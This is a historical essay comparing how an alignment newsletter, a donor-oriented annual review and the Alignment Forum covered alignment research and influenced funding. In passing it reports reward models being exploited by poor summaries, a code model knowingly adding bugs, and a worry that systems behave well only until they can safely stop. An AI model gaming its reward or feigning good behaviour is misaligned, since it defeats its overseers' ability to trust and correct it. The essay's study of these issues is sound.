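Authors will have more protection than they had on the Forum. The whole board hears appeals, and a member of a separate advisory board can act as ombudsman for complaints against editors. The founders also plan to pay reviewers, who will write a guide to each accepted paper explaining its contribution and weaknesses. In 2020 Riedel wanted experts to judge batches of papers for the database, but he was running it as a side project.

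In their latest announcement, the editors were inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Until they do, anyone else with a suitable paper has to email them to ask for an invitation.

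## How disputed kinds of work were treated

Shah, Larks and the Forum's administrators mostly worked without written criteria, so the best way to compare what they included is to look at how all three outlets treated the same work. People could reasonably argue about whether to include MIRI's mathematics, robustness research, language models and the methods for training them on human feedback, or Elicit, a research assistant that a small organisation called Ought built as an alignment project.

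### Agent foundations

Shah admitted that he often left out good work in agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. His issue titles fit that admission. From issue 54 he usually named a topic in the title, and the Forum's index of the newsletter lists 120 titles from then until the end. Only three are plainly about agent foundations:

- Issue 127 is about Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's way of describing how to divide the world into an agent and its environment.
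- Issue 143 is about how an agent that is part of its environment can reason about it probabilistically.
- Issue 163 is about finite factored sets, another of Garrabrant's theories, which works out the order of events and what caused what from the structure of a set of possibilities.

That is a small number for one of the three approaches the Forum had introduced to newcomers at its launch. But Shah did highlight what MIRI considered its most interesting public work of 2020, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Infra-Bayesianism is Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complicated for it to model. Shah named issue 127 after Cartesian frames, and the title of issue 143 describes the problem that infra-Bayesianism addresses.

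Larks admired MIRI's mathematics because hardly anyone else would have done it, but he missed infra-Bayesianism, which the newsletter's editor handled better despite finding it difficult. A reader commenting on Larks's 2021 review asked why infra-Bayesianism had not appeared that year or the year before. Larks replied that on reflection it did seem to be affiliated with MIRI, and that he might add it if he had time. He had also left Kosoy's research agenda unreviewed in 2018. He reviewed work by organisation, which worked badly for Kosoy because she did much of hers in public posts that he did not automatically connect with MIRI.

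Larks's labels don't help much either. In 2019 he gave the ML_safety tag to a paper by Kosoy, although it was a theoretical result about a learner that asks a person for help to avoid irreversible mistakes. In 2021 he gave the Agent Foundations tag to a CHAI paper about how machines sacrifice whatever their goals leave out.

Larks admired MIRI but had reservations about it. In 2019 two academic philosophers criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how to choose when others may be able to predict the choice. Larks thought their criticisms were mistaken, but that they had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood the academic work they were attacking. He thought MIRI's secrecy had probably worsened its isolation from academia.

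The Forum favoured agent foundations more than either Shah or Larks did. Its developers had imported MIRI's whole archive, and two of the eight people who could promote outsiders' posts worked at MIRI. Votes are weaker evidence of this preference. Issue 163 of Shah's newsletter, which covered Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets, has a Forum score of 26, the joint highest of any numbered issue. Larks also called Garrabrant's paper on the subject excellent. However, issue 172, which contained an apology and a list of jobs and prizes, has a score of 25, so a high score may not show approval of the research an issue covered.

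### Robustness and the Hendrycks papers

Shah covered robustness heavily. Dan Hendrycks wrote summaries on it, and the subject appeared in the titles of issues 57, 66, 72 and 76. Issue 62 was about adversarial examples.

The title of issue 66 distinguishes capability robustness from alignment robustness. A cleaning robot moved to an unfamiliar house lacks capability robustness if it keeps bumping into the furniture. It lacks alignment robustness if it competently pursues the wrong goal, for example by throwing away the children's drawings because its previous owners wanted bare walls. Researchers who define alignment by what a system is trying to do can count only the second failure, which would put much of the academic work on image classifiers outside alignment.

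When Riedel and Deibel released their bibliographic database, it included Hendrycks's paper on AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more reliable by training them on mixtures of altered pictures. It left out his paper on common corruptions, which tests classifiers on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures. The machine-learning researcher who complained about the missing papers from Zico Kolter's group complained about this too. He pointed out that the two papers had the same first author and came out in the same year. The missing one had four times as many citations, enough to put it far ahead of everything on the database's list for 2019. The main difference he could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

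He thought this sort of bias mainly hurt junior PhD students. He admitted he was biased himself, because he had written a paper with the two students he named, Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan.

Riedel replied that Hendrycks's papers were "very borderline" and that he would probably reject them if he were deciding again. The database's test was whether researchers would have written a paper even if nobody had worried about transformative AI, and he thought they would have written these. He did not doubt the papers' quality. The critic accepted that somebody would probably have published similar papers within three years, but thought it unreasonable to demand that a paper be harder to replace than that. He said most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail the same test.

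The critic suggested including early papers that had started an important line of research, such as the first ones on adversarial examples. Riedel liked the idea but could not carry it out. Even after reading the abstracts of some papers the critic recommended, he couldn't tell that they were notable. Total citation counts would not have helped, because he needed to know how often researchers working on transformative AI had cited a paper.

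Hendrycks was advising alignment researchers on what to read about robustness, while the compilers of a safety bibliography doubted that his own papers belonged in it. Riedel explained that he wanted topics unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, and papers that researchers in that field were more likely than others to want to read. He was not asking about an author's motives. Shah wanted much the same, but he and Hendrycks could use their own expertise to judge whether a robustness paper was useful. Riedel could not, and asking whether a paper would have appeared anyway can exclude a useful one just because many people were interested in its subject. That question may suit donors, but it makes less sense for a bibliography of the field, since a researcher who needs a way to test image classifiers needs it even if somebody else would have produced it.

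Larks fell somewhere between them. In 2019 he reviewed robustness experiments by safety teams but asked how they would help with much more powerful systems. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had looked for rare, disastrous failures in an agent by first searching earlier versions of it, in which failures were easier to find. Larks found this interesting but doubted that it would reveal failures that appear only as a system becomes more capable. In 2021 he reviewed two papers by Hendrycks and colleagues in CHAI's section, tagging one Overview and the other ValueLearning. The overview described open problems in robustness, monitoring and alignment. He thought little in it was new to his readers, but he recommended it to newcomers who wanted to do technical work.

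The Forum's administrators accepted or rejected posts and did not review papers, so an academic paper usually appeared there only if somebody wrote about it. Shah often did, since the Forum carried his newsletter. In 2019 a reader told him that the comments under a newsletter issue were a poor place to discuss a paper, because each issue covered many papers and few people would look there for comments on a particular one. The reader suggested giving the most important papers their own link posts. Shah expected very few other people to comment on them but thought the idea was worth trying.

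### Language models before and after GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI released only a much smaller version at first because it feared malicious uses.

Shah made the GPT-2 announcement a highlight. Highlights came before the "Technical AI alignment" heading, so readers could see that he thought GPT-2 was important but not whether he counted it as alignment research. His opinion was entirely about the development of AI and did not discuss how anyone might align such a system. He was surprised that OpenAI had achieved so much with only about ten times more data and a model about ten times larger. He thought the result strongly supported the idea that enough computing power and varied data could produce generally capable AI in this way.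 He left the argument over OpenAI's decision to withhold the model to people who had followed the debate.

Larks was more interested in OpenAI's decision to delay the release of GPT-2. In his 2019 review he discussed the model in the introduction to OpenAI's section, not among the research papers, and gave it no tag. He called the delay "a noble effort" to start a conversation about what researchers should publish, though he doubted that the model could do much harm.

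In September 2019 OpenAI used GPT-2 for work much closer to alignment. People compared pieces of text that GPT-2 had written, and researchers trained a second program, called a reward model, to predict which piece they would prefer. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the summarisation tasks needed 60,000 human judgements. The judges preferred sentences copied whole from the original text, so the training taught GPT-2 their preference for copying, which OpenAI had not wanted it to learn.

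*Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* presents this kind of learning as a way to make AI safe for real-world tasks. It would count as alignment research under almost any definition from the period. But Larks's 2019 section on OpenAI has no entry for it. The four works with entries are a proposal for regulating AI through private companies, an essay and a talk by Christiano, and an argument that AI safety needs social scientists. None reports an experiment on a neural network. Larks apologised in advance for overlooking useful work, so he may have missed the paper. Donors who relied on that section would still not have learned about one of the more practical things OpenAI's safety researchers had done that year.

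Shah did include this work in his newsletter. When OpenAI published better results on summarisation in 2020, he presented them as progress on the earlier work and posted a draft of his entry for comment. This time OpenAI paid contractors by the hour and explained carefully what it wanted. It also penalised the system for moving too far from its starting point, because without a strong enough penalty the system produced bad summaries that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the system's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by the original posters. Shah thought the paper was a great look at large-scale learning from human feedback. He concluded that good data mattered a lot and that pursuing the learned reward without limit was unsafe even with a very large model.

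One commenter was less impressed by the evaluation. As far as he could tell, the people who judged the final summaries had also supplied the training preferences, so it was unsurprising that they liked the results. Another reader found that OpenAI's summary of *Frankenstein* got most of the plot right but missed the moral about a scientist meddling with powers he could not control. He thought it fair to call such a system "not aligned". Summarisation may therefore have been a harder test of alignment than the preference scores suggested.

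Shah probably filed both OpenAI papers under "Learning human intent", a heading in his alignment section. He later used that heading for a paper by Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues about training language models to answer questions instead of continuing the text. So he seems to have treated a new language model as news about AI, but treated methods for getting it to do what people wanted as alignment research.

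That division became harder to maintain after GPT-3 came out in 2020. Shah put GPT-3 ahead of a list of complete proposals for alignment in the title of issue 102. The title of issue 141 was about the case for practising alignment on GPT-3 and other large models. In issue 152, he highlighted a paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues on getting GPT-3 to do useful tasks by giving it suitable text to continue. According to the issue's title in the index, people had overestimated how well this worked. Only one of the 48 titles from issue 54 to issue 101 is clearly about a language model ("a surprisingly good chatbot"), compared with about ten of the next 72.

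In 2021 Larks still discussed GPT-3 in the introduction to the section on OpenAI, as one of the organisation's biggest achievements in AI capabilities. He and Shah gave different labels to OpenAI's evaluation of the technology behind Copilot, a programming assistant, though each label accurately described part of the paper. The evaluation found that if a user's code contained mistakes, the model tended to add more, even though it could write better code. This is the opposite of Christiano's example of the assistant that buys apples by mistake, because the model was able to do what the user wanted but was not trying to. Shah called the behaviour misalignment in the title of issue 157. Larks saw a possible safety lesson in it, but he tagged the paper Capabilities because most of it seemed likely to make AI more powerful.

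They also disagreed about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. The title of one of Shah's newsletter issues was about it, while Larks tagged it Other. Larks tagged a DeepMind paper on reducing offensive output NearTerm, which fits the low weight he gave to present-day harms. Someone looking for alignment research on language models in his 2021 review would have had to try several tags.

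The newsletter's last issue, in July 2022, followed much the same pattern as the one on GPT-2. Shah highlighted Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), above the alignment heading. Gopher had beaten the previous best result on 100 of 124 tasks. His only opinion in the highlights was about a second DeepMind model, Chinchilla, and what it implied about how soon transformative AI might arrive. But his summary of Gopher included evidence about controlling language models. Larger versions normally gave more offensive replies to offensive users, but slightly less offensive replies when instructed to be respectful and polite.

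In the same issue, Shah's "Technical AI alignment" section included a paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on harms from language models. He told readers that the paper did not cover alignment risks, and he recommended another that did. By then, at least, inclusion under that heading was poor evidence that Shah considered an item alignment research.

### Elicit

Ought began as a test of Christiano's ideas about amplification. In its early experiments, people each worked on a small piece of a problem. Larks suspected that producing answers this way had gone worse than Ought expected, and by 2019 Ought had moved on to the easier task of evaluating existing answers. Larks did not hold the disappointing results against Ought, writing that if Christiano was completely wrong, it would be useful to find out early. He tagged a paper in his section on Ought "Amplification", and early in 2020 Shah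 referred to this kind of experiment in the title of issue 86.

By the end of 2021 Ought was building Elicit, which used language models to help people review research and think of new directions. Larks described Elicit in one sentence and gave the only paper in Ought's section the tag "Capabilities". The paper tested language models on practical tasks, such as classifying the ethics statements in conference papers, to measure how close they were to automating valuable work. The tag was fair, but a donor could have concluded that Ought had stopped doing alignment research and started making products.

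One of Ought's co-founders replied under the review. He gave two reasons why Elicit was relevant to alignment:

1. Developers can train a system to produce a whole answer directly, or they can divide the work into steps and train systems to do those. Ought thought the second method might be safer, but only if it could keep up with the first as models improved. Elicit was a way to test this on real questions, such as what the scientific literature says about a subject. AI assistants would gradually take over more of the work of dividing up the task.
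2. If AI was going to become much more capable, it should help people make good plans and work out what was true at least as much as it helped them persuade others. He cited Ajeya Cotra's essay on aligning large models, apparently the same one Shah had featured in issue 141.

The first reason makes Elicit an alignment experiment if Ought compares the two methods. User satisfaction could not replace that comparison, because users might like a research assistant however it worked inside. The second reason is about AI safety more broadly. A tool that helps policy researchers reach better conclusions might reduce the danger from AI without making any AI system pursue what its users intend.

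### The cases compared

| Work | Newsletter | Annual reviews | Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Often left out, though three issue titles feature it | Praised, but infra-Bayesianism missing in 2020 and 2021; tags inconsistent | MIRI archive imported; introductory series at launch |
| Robustness | Regular coverage and several issue titles | Listed, with doubts about its relevance to more powerful AI | Academic papers mainly inside the newsletter |
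| GPT-2 | Highlight above the alignment heading | OpenAI's introduction, no tag | Inside the newsletter |
| GPT-2 trained on human preferences | Listed, probably as alignment | No entry in OpenAI's section | Inside the newsletter |
| GPT-3 | First in the title of issue 102 | OpenAI's introduction in 2021, as a capabilities achievement | Inside the newsletter |
| Gopher | Highlight above the alignment heading | No review after 2021 | Inside the newsletter |
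| Ought and Elicit | Ought's kind of experiment in an issue title | Amplification tag in 2019, Capabilities in 2021 | Elicit defended on LessWrong, under Larks's review |

The three outlets covered many of the same subjects, so a reader of all three would have seen nearly everything in the table. They differed more in how they labelled and ranked the work. The Forum column is also less independent than it looks, because Shah chose much of its content.

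### Did prosaic alignment get too little attention?

Now that language models have succeeded, a critic could say these outlets sidelined prosaic alignment until GPT-3 made it impossible to ignore. Larks's omission of the human-preferences paper and the Forum's large archive of agent foundations work both support this criticism.

All three outlets gave prosaic alignment a good deal of attention before GPT-3, though they paid little attention to language models, which few alignment researchers were yet working on. The newsletter is strong evidence of this. About ten of the 48 titles from issue 54 to issue 101 are about robustness, learning people's preferences, or ways to supervise AI on tasks that are hard to judge, and none is plainly about agent foundations. In 2019, Shah considered which big idea his newsletter might be spreading too widely, and gave as an example his own general opposition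 to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI safety. The Forum had launched with a series on iterated amplification, a prosaic approach. Larks gave some of his highest praise in 2019 to papers that included machine-learning experiments, such as one by Ryan Carey on limiting how hard a system pursues an imperfect goal.

After the release of GPT-4, someone who had been active in LessWrong's alignment discussions in 2019 made a more serious criticism. He argued that researchers had studied problems that turned out to be fairly easy and later played down how seriously they had taken them. He cited a 2019 blog post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov as typical. They had explained that a household robot might break things while cleaning because its designers forgot to tell it not to, and they proposed that the robot infer such preferences from how people had already arranged the house.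 Larks had reviewed the related paper that year and thought its central insight was good.

The critic imagined a robot that cleaned well, broke nothing and let people switch it off. He wrote that anyone who took the blog post literally should agree that building such a robot would solve a substantial part of the problem, but he expected many LessWrong users to say that this had never been the hard part. Another participant did say something similar, and found an older comment warning that methods for protecting vases might fail on superintelligent machines. The critic replied that the comment was about the need for solutions that would keep working as AI improved, and did not claim that the household problem was easy. He accepted that alignment might be hard for other reasons.

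Shah conceded that when he entered the field in late 2017, he thought the task was to construct a goal that an AI system could safely pursue, a view he now considered clearly wrong. He had also expected ordinary deep learning to fall short of AGI, until OpenAI Five surprised him in 2018 and he spent months working out why. But even then he had not agreed with LessWrong's usual view, and he said his series on value learning came largely from his moving away from it.

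Christiano defended his record, noting that he had repeatedly written that AI systems would learn to predict what people approved of long before they became catastrophically dangerous. His main worries were that people would not understand the actions a very capable system proposed, and that a system might behave well only until it could safely stop. He admitted that he had overestimated how important training on long tasks by trial and error would be. The critic agreed that Christiano's past views looked better than most, but said they had spread far less widely on LessWrong than more pessimistic ones.

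The critic was right that a problem many people worked on had become much easier, at least for systems no more capable than people. But researchers' publications did not fully reflect their beliefs. By 2017 Christiano expected human feedback to work fairly well on language models, and he chose his research at OpenAI accordingly, but he said his public writing did not make this clear. Shah warned against reading too much into conference papers, because satisfying reviewers often meant leaving out the real reasons for the work. He had heard of one reviewer who found a paper technically sound but recommended rejecting it because it was motivated by AGI safety, which the reviewer did not believe in.

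## What the reviews and grant decisions had to do with each other

Of the three outlets, Larks's reviews are the most likely to have affected donations, since he wrote them for donors. In the comments on the 2018 edition, he said he found papers by checking organisations' and authors' websites, following citations in both directions, asking organisations what else he should read, and coming across some things by chance on social media. He also read Shah's newsletter, so a paper that Shah listed was more likely to reach him. He might then count it in favour of the organisation behind it, and one of his readers might give that organisation money. Larks documented the first step himself, but the best evidence for the later steps is what he did with his own money.

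### Output, budgets and reserves

Larks had no formula for comparing a charity's output with its budget. In 2018 he wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had weighed the two subjectively.

Larks's clearest comparison that year was between CSER in Cambridge and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small, dispersed group that also studied several kinds of existential risk. CSER had an annual budget of about $1 million. GCRI spent about $140,000 in 2018 and had only one full-time researcher, Seth Baum. Larks was not sure that GCRI had produced less in total on far less money, so he thought GCRI looked significantly better.

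This argument depended on a reasonably complete count of papers. CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, replied with a list of 14 more publications from the same period. Several were about conservation or disasters, which a donor interested in AI could reasonably ignore, but he singled out one as especially insightful, a new way of classifying global catastrophic risks. He also noted that he had spent much of 2016 and 2017 setting up another research centre, which a count of CSER's papers would miss.

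Larks also estimated each organisation's runway, which is how long its current reserves would last at its planned budget. In 2019 he divided cash and pledged funding by planned spending for 2020, which gave about 1.4 years for MIRI ($9.35 million divided by $6.8 million) and about 2.2 years for CHAI ($4.65 million divided by $2.15 million).

| | Spent in 2018 | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Reserves | Runway |
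|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $3.75m | $6.0m | $6.8m | $9.35m | 1.4 years |
| CHAI | $1.45m | $2.0m | $2.15m | $4.65m | 2.2 years |
| GCRI | $0.14m | $0.25m | $0.25m | $0.31m | 1.2 years |

Larks called the calculation naive and the results only suggestive. One weakness is that it used planned budgets, which can differ from actual spending. In 2019 MIRI spent 25% more than it had planned a year earlier (the plan had left out a possible office purchase), and CHAI spent a third less. If their 2020 spending had differed from their budgets by the same proportions, MIRI's runway would have been about 1.1 years and CHAI's about 3.2.

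The 2018 estimates are also hard to compare with later ones, because that year Larks subtracted funding already committed for the coming year from a charity's budget before dividing its reserves by the remainder. A charity with $2 million in reserve, a $2 million budget and a separate promise of $1 million a year would have had two years of runway by this method, but only one if Larks had divided its reserves by its full budget.

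He used runway, the time a charity's reserves would last, to judge how urgently it needed money. In 2018 he gave less weight to appeals from charities that wanted more than a year's reserves, and he thought large reserves let an organisation ignore its donors. He argued that donors who insisted on small reserves would do good in the long run. A cautious charity would cut its spending to make its money last longer, and donors would then decide that it needed less in reserve. This would repeat until the charity's budget reached zero and its funding had gone to groups that spent more promptly. The argument assumes that a charity would keep cutting its work to protect its reserves, which few would do for long.

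One reader objected that a charity with 12 months of runway and one annual appeal would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks replied that he asked for the figures just before the December giving season, so a charity with a year's reserves could raise nothing for a year and still reach the following December, when donors could rescue it. But he came to think this was unfair, because it made him a donor of last resort who relied on other people to give first. He agreed that 18 months was more reasonable, and the 2019 review used that figure. This is one of the few documented cases of a comment changing how the reviews judged organisations.

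### Where Larks gave his own money

Larks published his conclusions in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Readers could decode the text in seconds but could not see his choice by accident. He wanted them to reach their own conclusions first, and in 2019 he strongly recommended that they do so. Shah had worried that his newsletter could cause an information cascade, and rot13 was an easy precaution against the same problem.

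Before 2018 Larks had supported MIRI and GCRI. His later plans changed a good deal:

| Review | Planned to give to | Reasons for not giving to others |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CHAI, GCRI, and individual researchers who had already done useful work | MIRI was secretive and already had a large budget. Oxford's rules made it expensive to fund researchers at FHI. |
| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, Ought, and the Long-Term Future Fund | MIRI was still secretive. FHI did not clearly need the money. CSER's research was not focused enough. |
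| 2021 | The Long-Term Future Fund | Many of the best groups were companies or had enough money. Others disclosed too little. |

He gave no amounts and mostly said what he intended to do. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and a few managers decide how to spend them.

His favourite papers had little to do with which organisations he supported. FHI and OpenAI each led two of the seven papers he called excellent in 2018, and DeepMind, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and a group of outside academics led one each. None came from CHAI or GCRI, the two organisations he decided to support. The only item he called excellent in either organisation's section was Shah's newsletter, which he listed as part of CHAI's output. He said the quality and volume of CHAI's work impressed him, so the newsletter probably helped CHAI a little, although he did not say how much.

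Larks had practical reasons for passing over the organisations whose papers he liked best. Small donations would hardly have helped OpenAI or DeepMind, and Oxford University required the Global Priorities Institute to have the money for a researcher's whole contract, usually four or five years, before hiring them. Larks thought this made research at the institute and at FHI much more expensive to fund.

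Runway did not determine his choices either. In 2019 MIRI's runway was just below his 18-month threshold and CHAI's was well above it, yet he decided against giving to MIRI and planned to give to CHAI. He acknowledged that CHAI's reserves made its need less urgent, but said there were few other ways to fund technical safety research. In 2018 Ought had only about six months of reserves, but he still thought it needed money slightly less than some other groups, possibly because it had applied to renew a large grant.

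Larks also had to change his mind about the Long-Term Future Fund before he gave to it. In 2017 he had complained that it hardly seemed to make any grants. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had set up the fund, replaced its management. Larks credited the change to two other critics and doubted that it would solve the problem. By the end of 2019 the new managers were paying for small projects that he could not have found or funded himself, and he decided to donate. Good research led him to consider an organisation, but whether he gave depended largely on what his money would add.

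### Signs of influence on other donors

Larks asked readers to tell him, and the organisations they supported, if a review had informed their donations. He did not report whether many did. The comments on the 2018 edition are mostly thanks, corrections and questions about his methods. The EA Forum gave that edition a prize and praised it in the announcement as a useful resource for learning about alignment, which is a different purpose from guiding donations.

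Organisations took the reviews seriously. They sent Larks their budgets, read drafts of their sections and corrected him in public. After he attacked the Effective Altruism Foundation's earlier focus on suffering, one of its researchers replied at length that its staff held a range of views and wanted to cooperate with people who disagreed. These organisations presumably thought donors were reading. That makes it more likely that the reviews affected where some money went, but it doesn't show how much.

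In a donor lottery, people pool donations and draw one winner, who decides where to give the whole sum and so has a good reason to research the choice. Adam Gleave, who won the 2017 lottery, gave some of the money to GCRI and some to AI Impacts, a small group in Berkeley that studied how quickly AI might develop. He published his reasoning, and Larks directed readers to it in the 2018 review.

In Larks's account, the donor therefore influenced the reviewer. Gleave had doubted whether AI Impacts could grow successfully. Larks mentioned this, raised a similar concern, and decided not to donate that year. Larks had read Gleave's warning first, so the two warnings were not independent, though someone who read both might have thought they were.

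Gleave had also advised GCRI to focus on quality over quantity. GCRI told Larks it had made changes to address this. It then published less in 2019, and said this was partly because it was putting quality first. Larks noticed the fall in output but planned to donate anyway, in case it was only a matter of timing. Judging GCRI by its annual output could easily have penalised it for following a donor's advice.

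In 2021 Larks tried to draw on the organisations' own knowledge by asking each one which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily, and he took this as a significant point in its favour. He recognised that the question favoured well-known and well-connected organisations, and that some respondents might have hoped for grants from the fund. He thought most had answered honestly, but they may have been repeating a reputation they had all heard from the same people.

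### The largest funder

Larks wrote his advice for individuals. Open Philanthropy, which advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had its own staff to assess grants. Larks estimated that it spent about $68.5 million on AI in roughly the year before his 2021 review. He put the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that year at $4.96 million, about two-thirds of it for AI, so Open Philanthropy spent roughly 20 times as much on AI.

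Open Philanthropy published little of its reasoning. In 2018 it awarded FHI $13.4 million over three years, and Larks found the public explanation too brief to help other donors. Open Philanthropy's staff may have read his reviews or Shah's newsletter, but explanations this brief reveal little about whether either affected a decision.

There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy and Larks judged people by different standards. Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship funded PhD students, seven in its first year and eight in its second. In 2021 Larks looked through the abstracts of what those students had published since 2019. More than half of the students had written nothing relevant to AI safety, and only two had co-written a paper he considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy did not intend the fellowship to be only for safety research, so this was not necessarily a failure, but students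 clearly did not need to write papers that Larks would list to get funding.

Small donors could still matter to the organisations that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, supported. In at least some cases it deliberately met only 50% or 60% of a charity's needs and left the rest for others. Larks thought this was a bad policy, because charities had to spend money on finding other donors, who each had to do their own research. The policy also meant his reviews could have an effect out of proportion to his readers' wealth, since those readers might fill the gap.

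In 2021 he repeated another reader's point that this funder's dominance made independent criticism of it difficult, because almost everyone qualified to evaluate it had received its money or might want it.

### Shared people and shared money

Some of the people who ran the outlets also helped distribute money. Oliver Habryka helped build the Alignment Forum and was one of the Long-Term Future Fund's four managers in 2019. Matt Wage, who led the fund that year, had supported the Forum. By 2021 Gleave had joined Habryka as a manager. Larks had reviewed a paper that Gleave wrote with Shah and others at CHAI.

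The Survival and Flourishing Fund was another link. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, whose money came from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. In its first round it gave away $880,000, including $260,000 to LessWrong. In 2021 it gave $1.9 million to LessWrong and its parent organisation, and $2.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka was therefore involved in two organisations funded by the same source.

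Larks had himself been a summer fellow at MIRI, under its earlier name, and had once applied for a job at FHI. In 2018 he said he had friends at ten of the organisations he reviewed, including MIRI and CHAI but not GCRI, and suggested that readers worried about bias could give more weight to the others. In 2019 he declined to judge two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because of conflicts of interest. Jess Riedel, who read a draft of that year's review, went on to compile the 2020 bibliography of safety research, which was an attempt at an explicit standard.

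These connections did not determine where Larks gave. He stopped supporting MIRI, although he had friends there and a history with the organization, and continued to support GCRI, where he had not mentioned any such ties.

An organisation could affect what donors saw in the reviews, as BERI did when Larks removed its section from the 2018 review at its request. He had sent BERI a draft of the section, and in the note that replaced it he called this a professional courtesy. The note also withdrew any suggestion that BERI might be a good place to donate, so the section had presumably been at least partly favourable. He gave no reason for BERI's request. Later readers did not see an assessment that earlier readers had seen. Any dispute was over by 2021, when BERI had a section again and Larks wrote that it would probably have been his second choice for a donation.

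Good work can lead to both promotion and funding without either causing the other, so these ties do not prove that a place on the Forum or in the newsletter led to a grant. A fund manager who admired someone's Forum posts might have admired the same ideas in an application. But the people involved did have the opportunity to notice the same researchers, and an unknown applicant had reason to worry about that.

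The grants don't show whether Larks's reviews influenced them. In its first round the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave GCRI $60,000 and CSER $40,000, which matches Larks's preference the year before. But the fund combined the opinions of many evaluators, and it gave its largest grant, $280,000, to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had no section in his 2018 review. In 2021 Larks thought he would have made 85% of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants by value, but he was judging them after the managers had chosen, so his agreement is no evidence that he influenced the managers' choices.

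Public criticism did not always change the managers' minds either. After the Long-Term Future Fund's first round in 2019, readers criticized one proposed grant, and Larks called their criticism accurate. The managers proposed the grant again in the next round, but CEA, which had to approve the fund's grants, rejected it. The grant was only 1.3% of the year's total, but Larks worried that some of the money might go to people because they belonged to the community and not because their work deserved it.

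Finding out whether listing helped people get funded would require comparing successful applicants with rejected ones whose work was about equally good, to see whether the successful ones had appeared more often on the Forum or in the newsletter before they applied. The fund had at least some of the necessary records. In 2021 it showed Larks the applications it had narrowly rejected that May, and he would have been happy to fund some of them. Neither he nor the fund appears to have published such a comparison.

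## What researchers and newcomers saw of the field

Larks could at least say where he had donated. Shah knew how many people received his newsletter but had little idea who most of them were. He tried to find out in April 2019 for the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, and published new figures two years later. Larks and the Forum's administrators seem to have published nothing comparable about their readers.

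### The newsletter's subscribers

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | Just over 50% | 39% |
| Click rate | 10–15% | 4% |
| People opening a typical issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| People clicking on a link | About 90–130 | About 100 |

Shah gave all of these figures except those in the last row, which are calculated from his rates. Twice as many people opened an issue in 2021, but the number who clicked on a link hardly changed. Shah thought that readers had less need to click because his summaries now explained more, and that each issue had fewer items that might interest them. So the extra readers probably learned about papers mostly from his summaries.

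The open rates are only a rough guide. At the start of the pandemic they alternated between under 20% and over 40%, and Shah had no idea why. The figures also leave out people who read the newsletter on the Forum, LessWrong or Twitter.

About 520 subscribers, more than half of the first year's growth, joined in seven weeks. Shah attributed 229 of them to his own launch announcement. Another 112 arrived after Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed his favourite newsletters in a tweet. About 66 came over two weeks from a post on Scott Alexander's blog and from LessWrong featuring issue 13, though some of those may have come from Brundage's tweet. Shah credited a further 36 to Rosie Campbell's recommendation, but some of them may have come from the Alignment Forum, which launched the same day. He could no longer explain the remaining 77.

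Many early subscribers therefore probably heard about the newsletter from people who already followed AI safety. Growth later slowed. The EA Forum's figure for May 2022 was only about 160 higher than the one Shah gave 13 months earlier, although by May 2022 he had published nothing for several months.

### Who the subscribers were

By Shah's estimate, at most 200 of his 889 subscribers worked in the field. To find out about the rest, he picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up:

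| Category | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Could not easily be found | 5 |
| Existential-risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
| People involved with AI startups | 2 |

He had met eight of the 25 and heard of two more. He found it very hard to work out why the people he didn't know had subscribed.

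Six of the 25 subscribers sampled were researchers with no obvious interest in existential risk, which is the best evidence that the newsletter reached people outside the field. If the sample was typical, about 210 of the 889 subscribers were like them, but the sample was so small that the number could easily have been anywhere from 100 to 400. These researchers may also have subscribed for Shah's coverage of general machine learning and skipped everything about alignment.

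One reader thought the missing subscribers might be people hoping to enter the field. The annual survey of effective altruists got about 2,500 responses, and the reader guessed that between 10% and 70% of the movement had answered, so there might be about 10,000 effective altruists. About 16% of respondents considered AI risk a top priority. If that share held across the movement and half of those people were pursuing a career in the field, there would be roughly 1,000 of them, close to the number of subscribers.

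The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same calculation with the reader's own range of 10% to 70% gives anything from about 290 to 2,000 people, and the final step of taking half was a guess. Shah would have estimated that 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field, though he accepted that there might be a large group he had never met.

### What readers used it for

Shah was surprised that so many people outside the field found the newsletter valuable, because he wrote for technical safety researchers and left much of their jargon unexplained. He wondered whether some subscribers only thought they understood it, or liked feeling part of an elite who did. A second-year college student replied cheerfully that the second explanation might be true of them for now, but that they also looked up whatever they didn't understand and were starting to build some knowledge that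 way.

Another reader, who was not seriously involved in AI research, skimmed the newsletter to keep a rough view of the field and planned to catch up from the archive if they joined it in a few years. For people like this, the archive was a kind of textbook, organized under Shah's headings.

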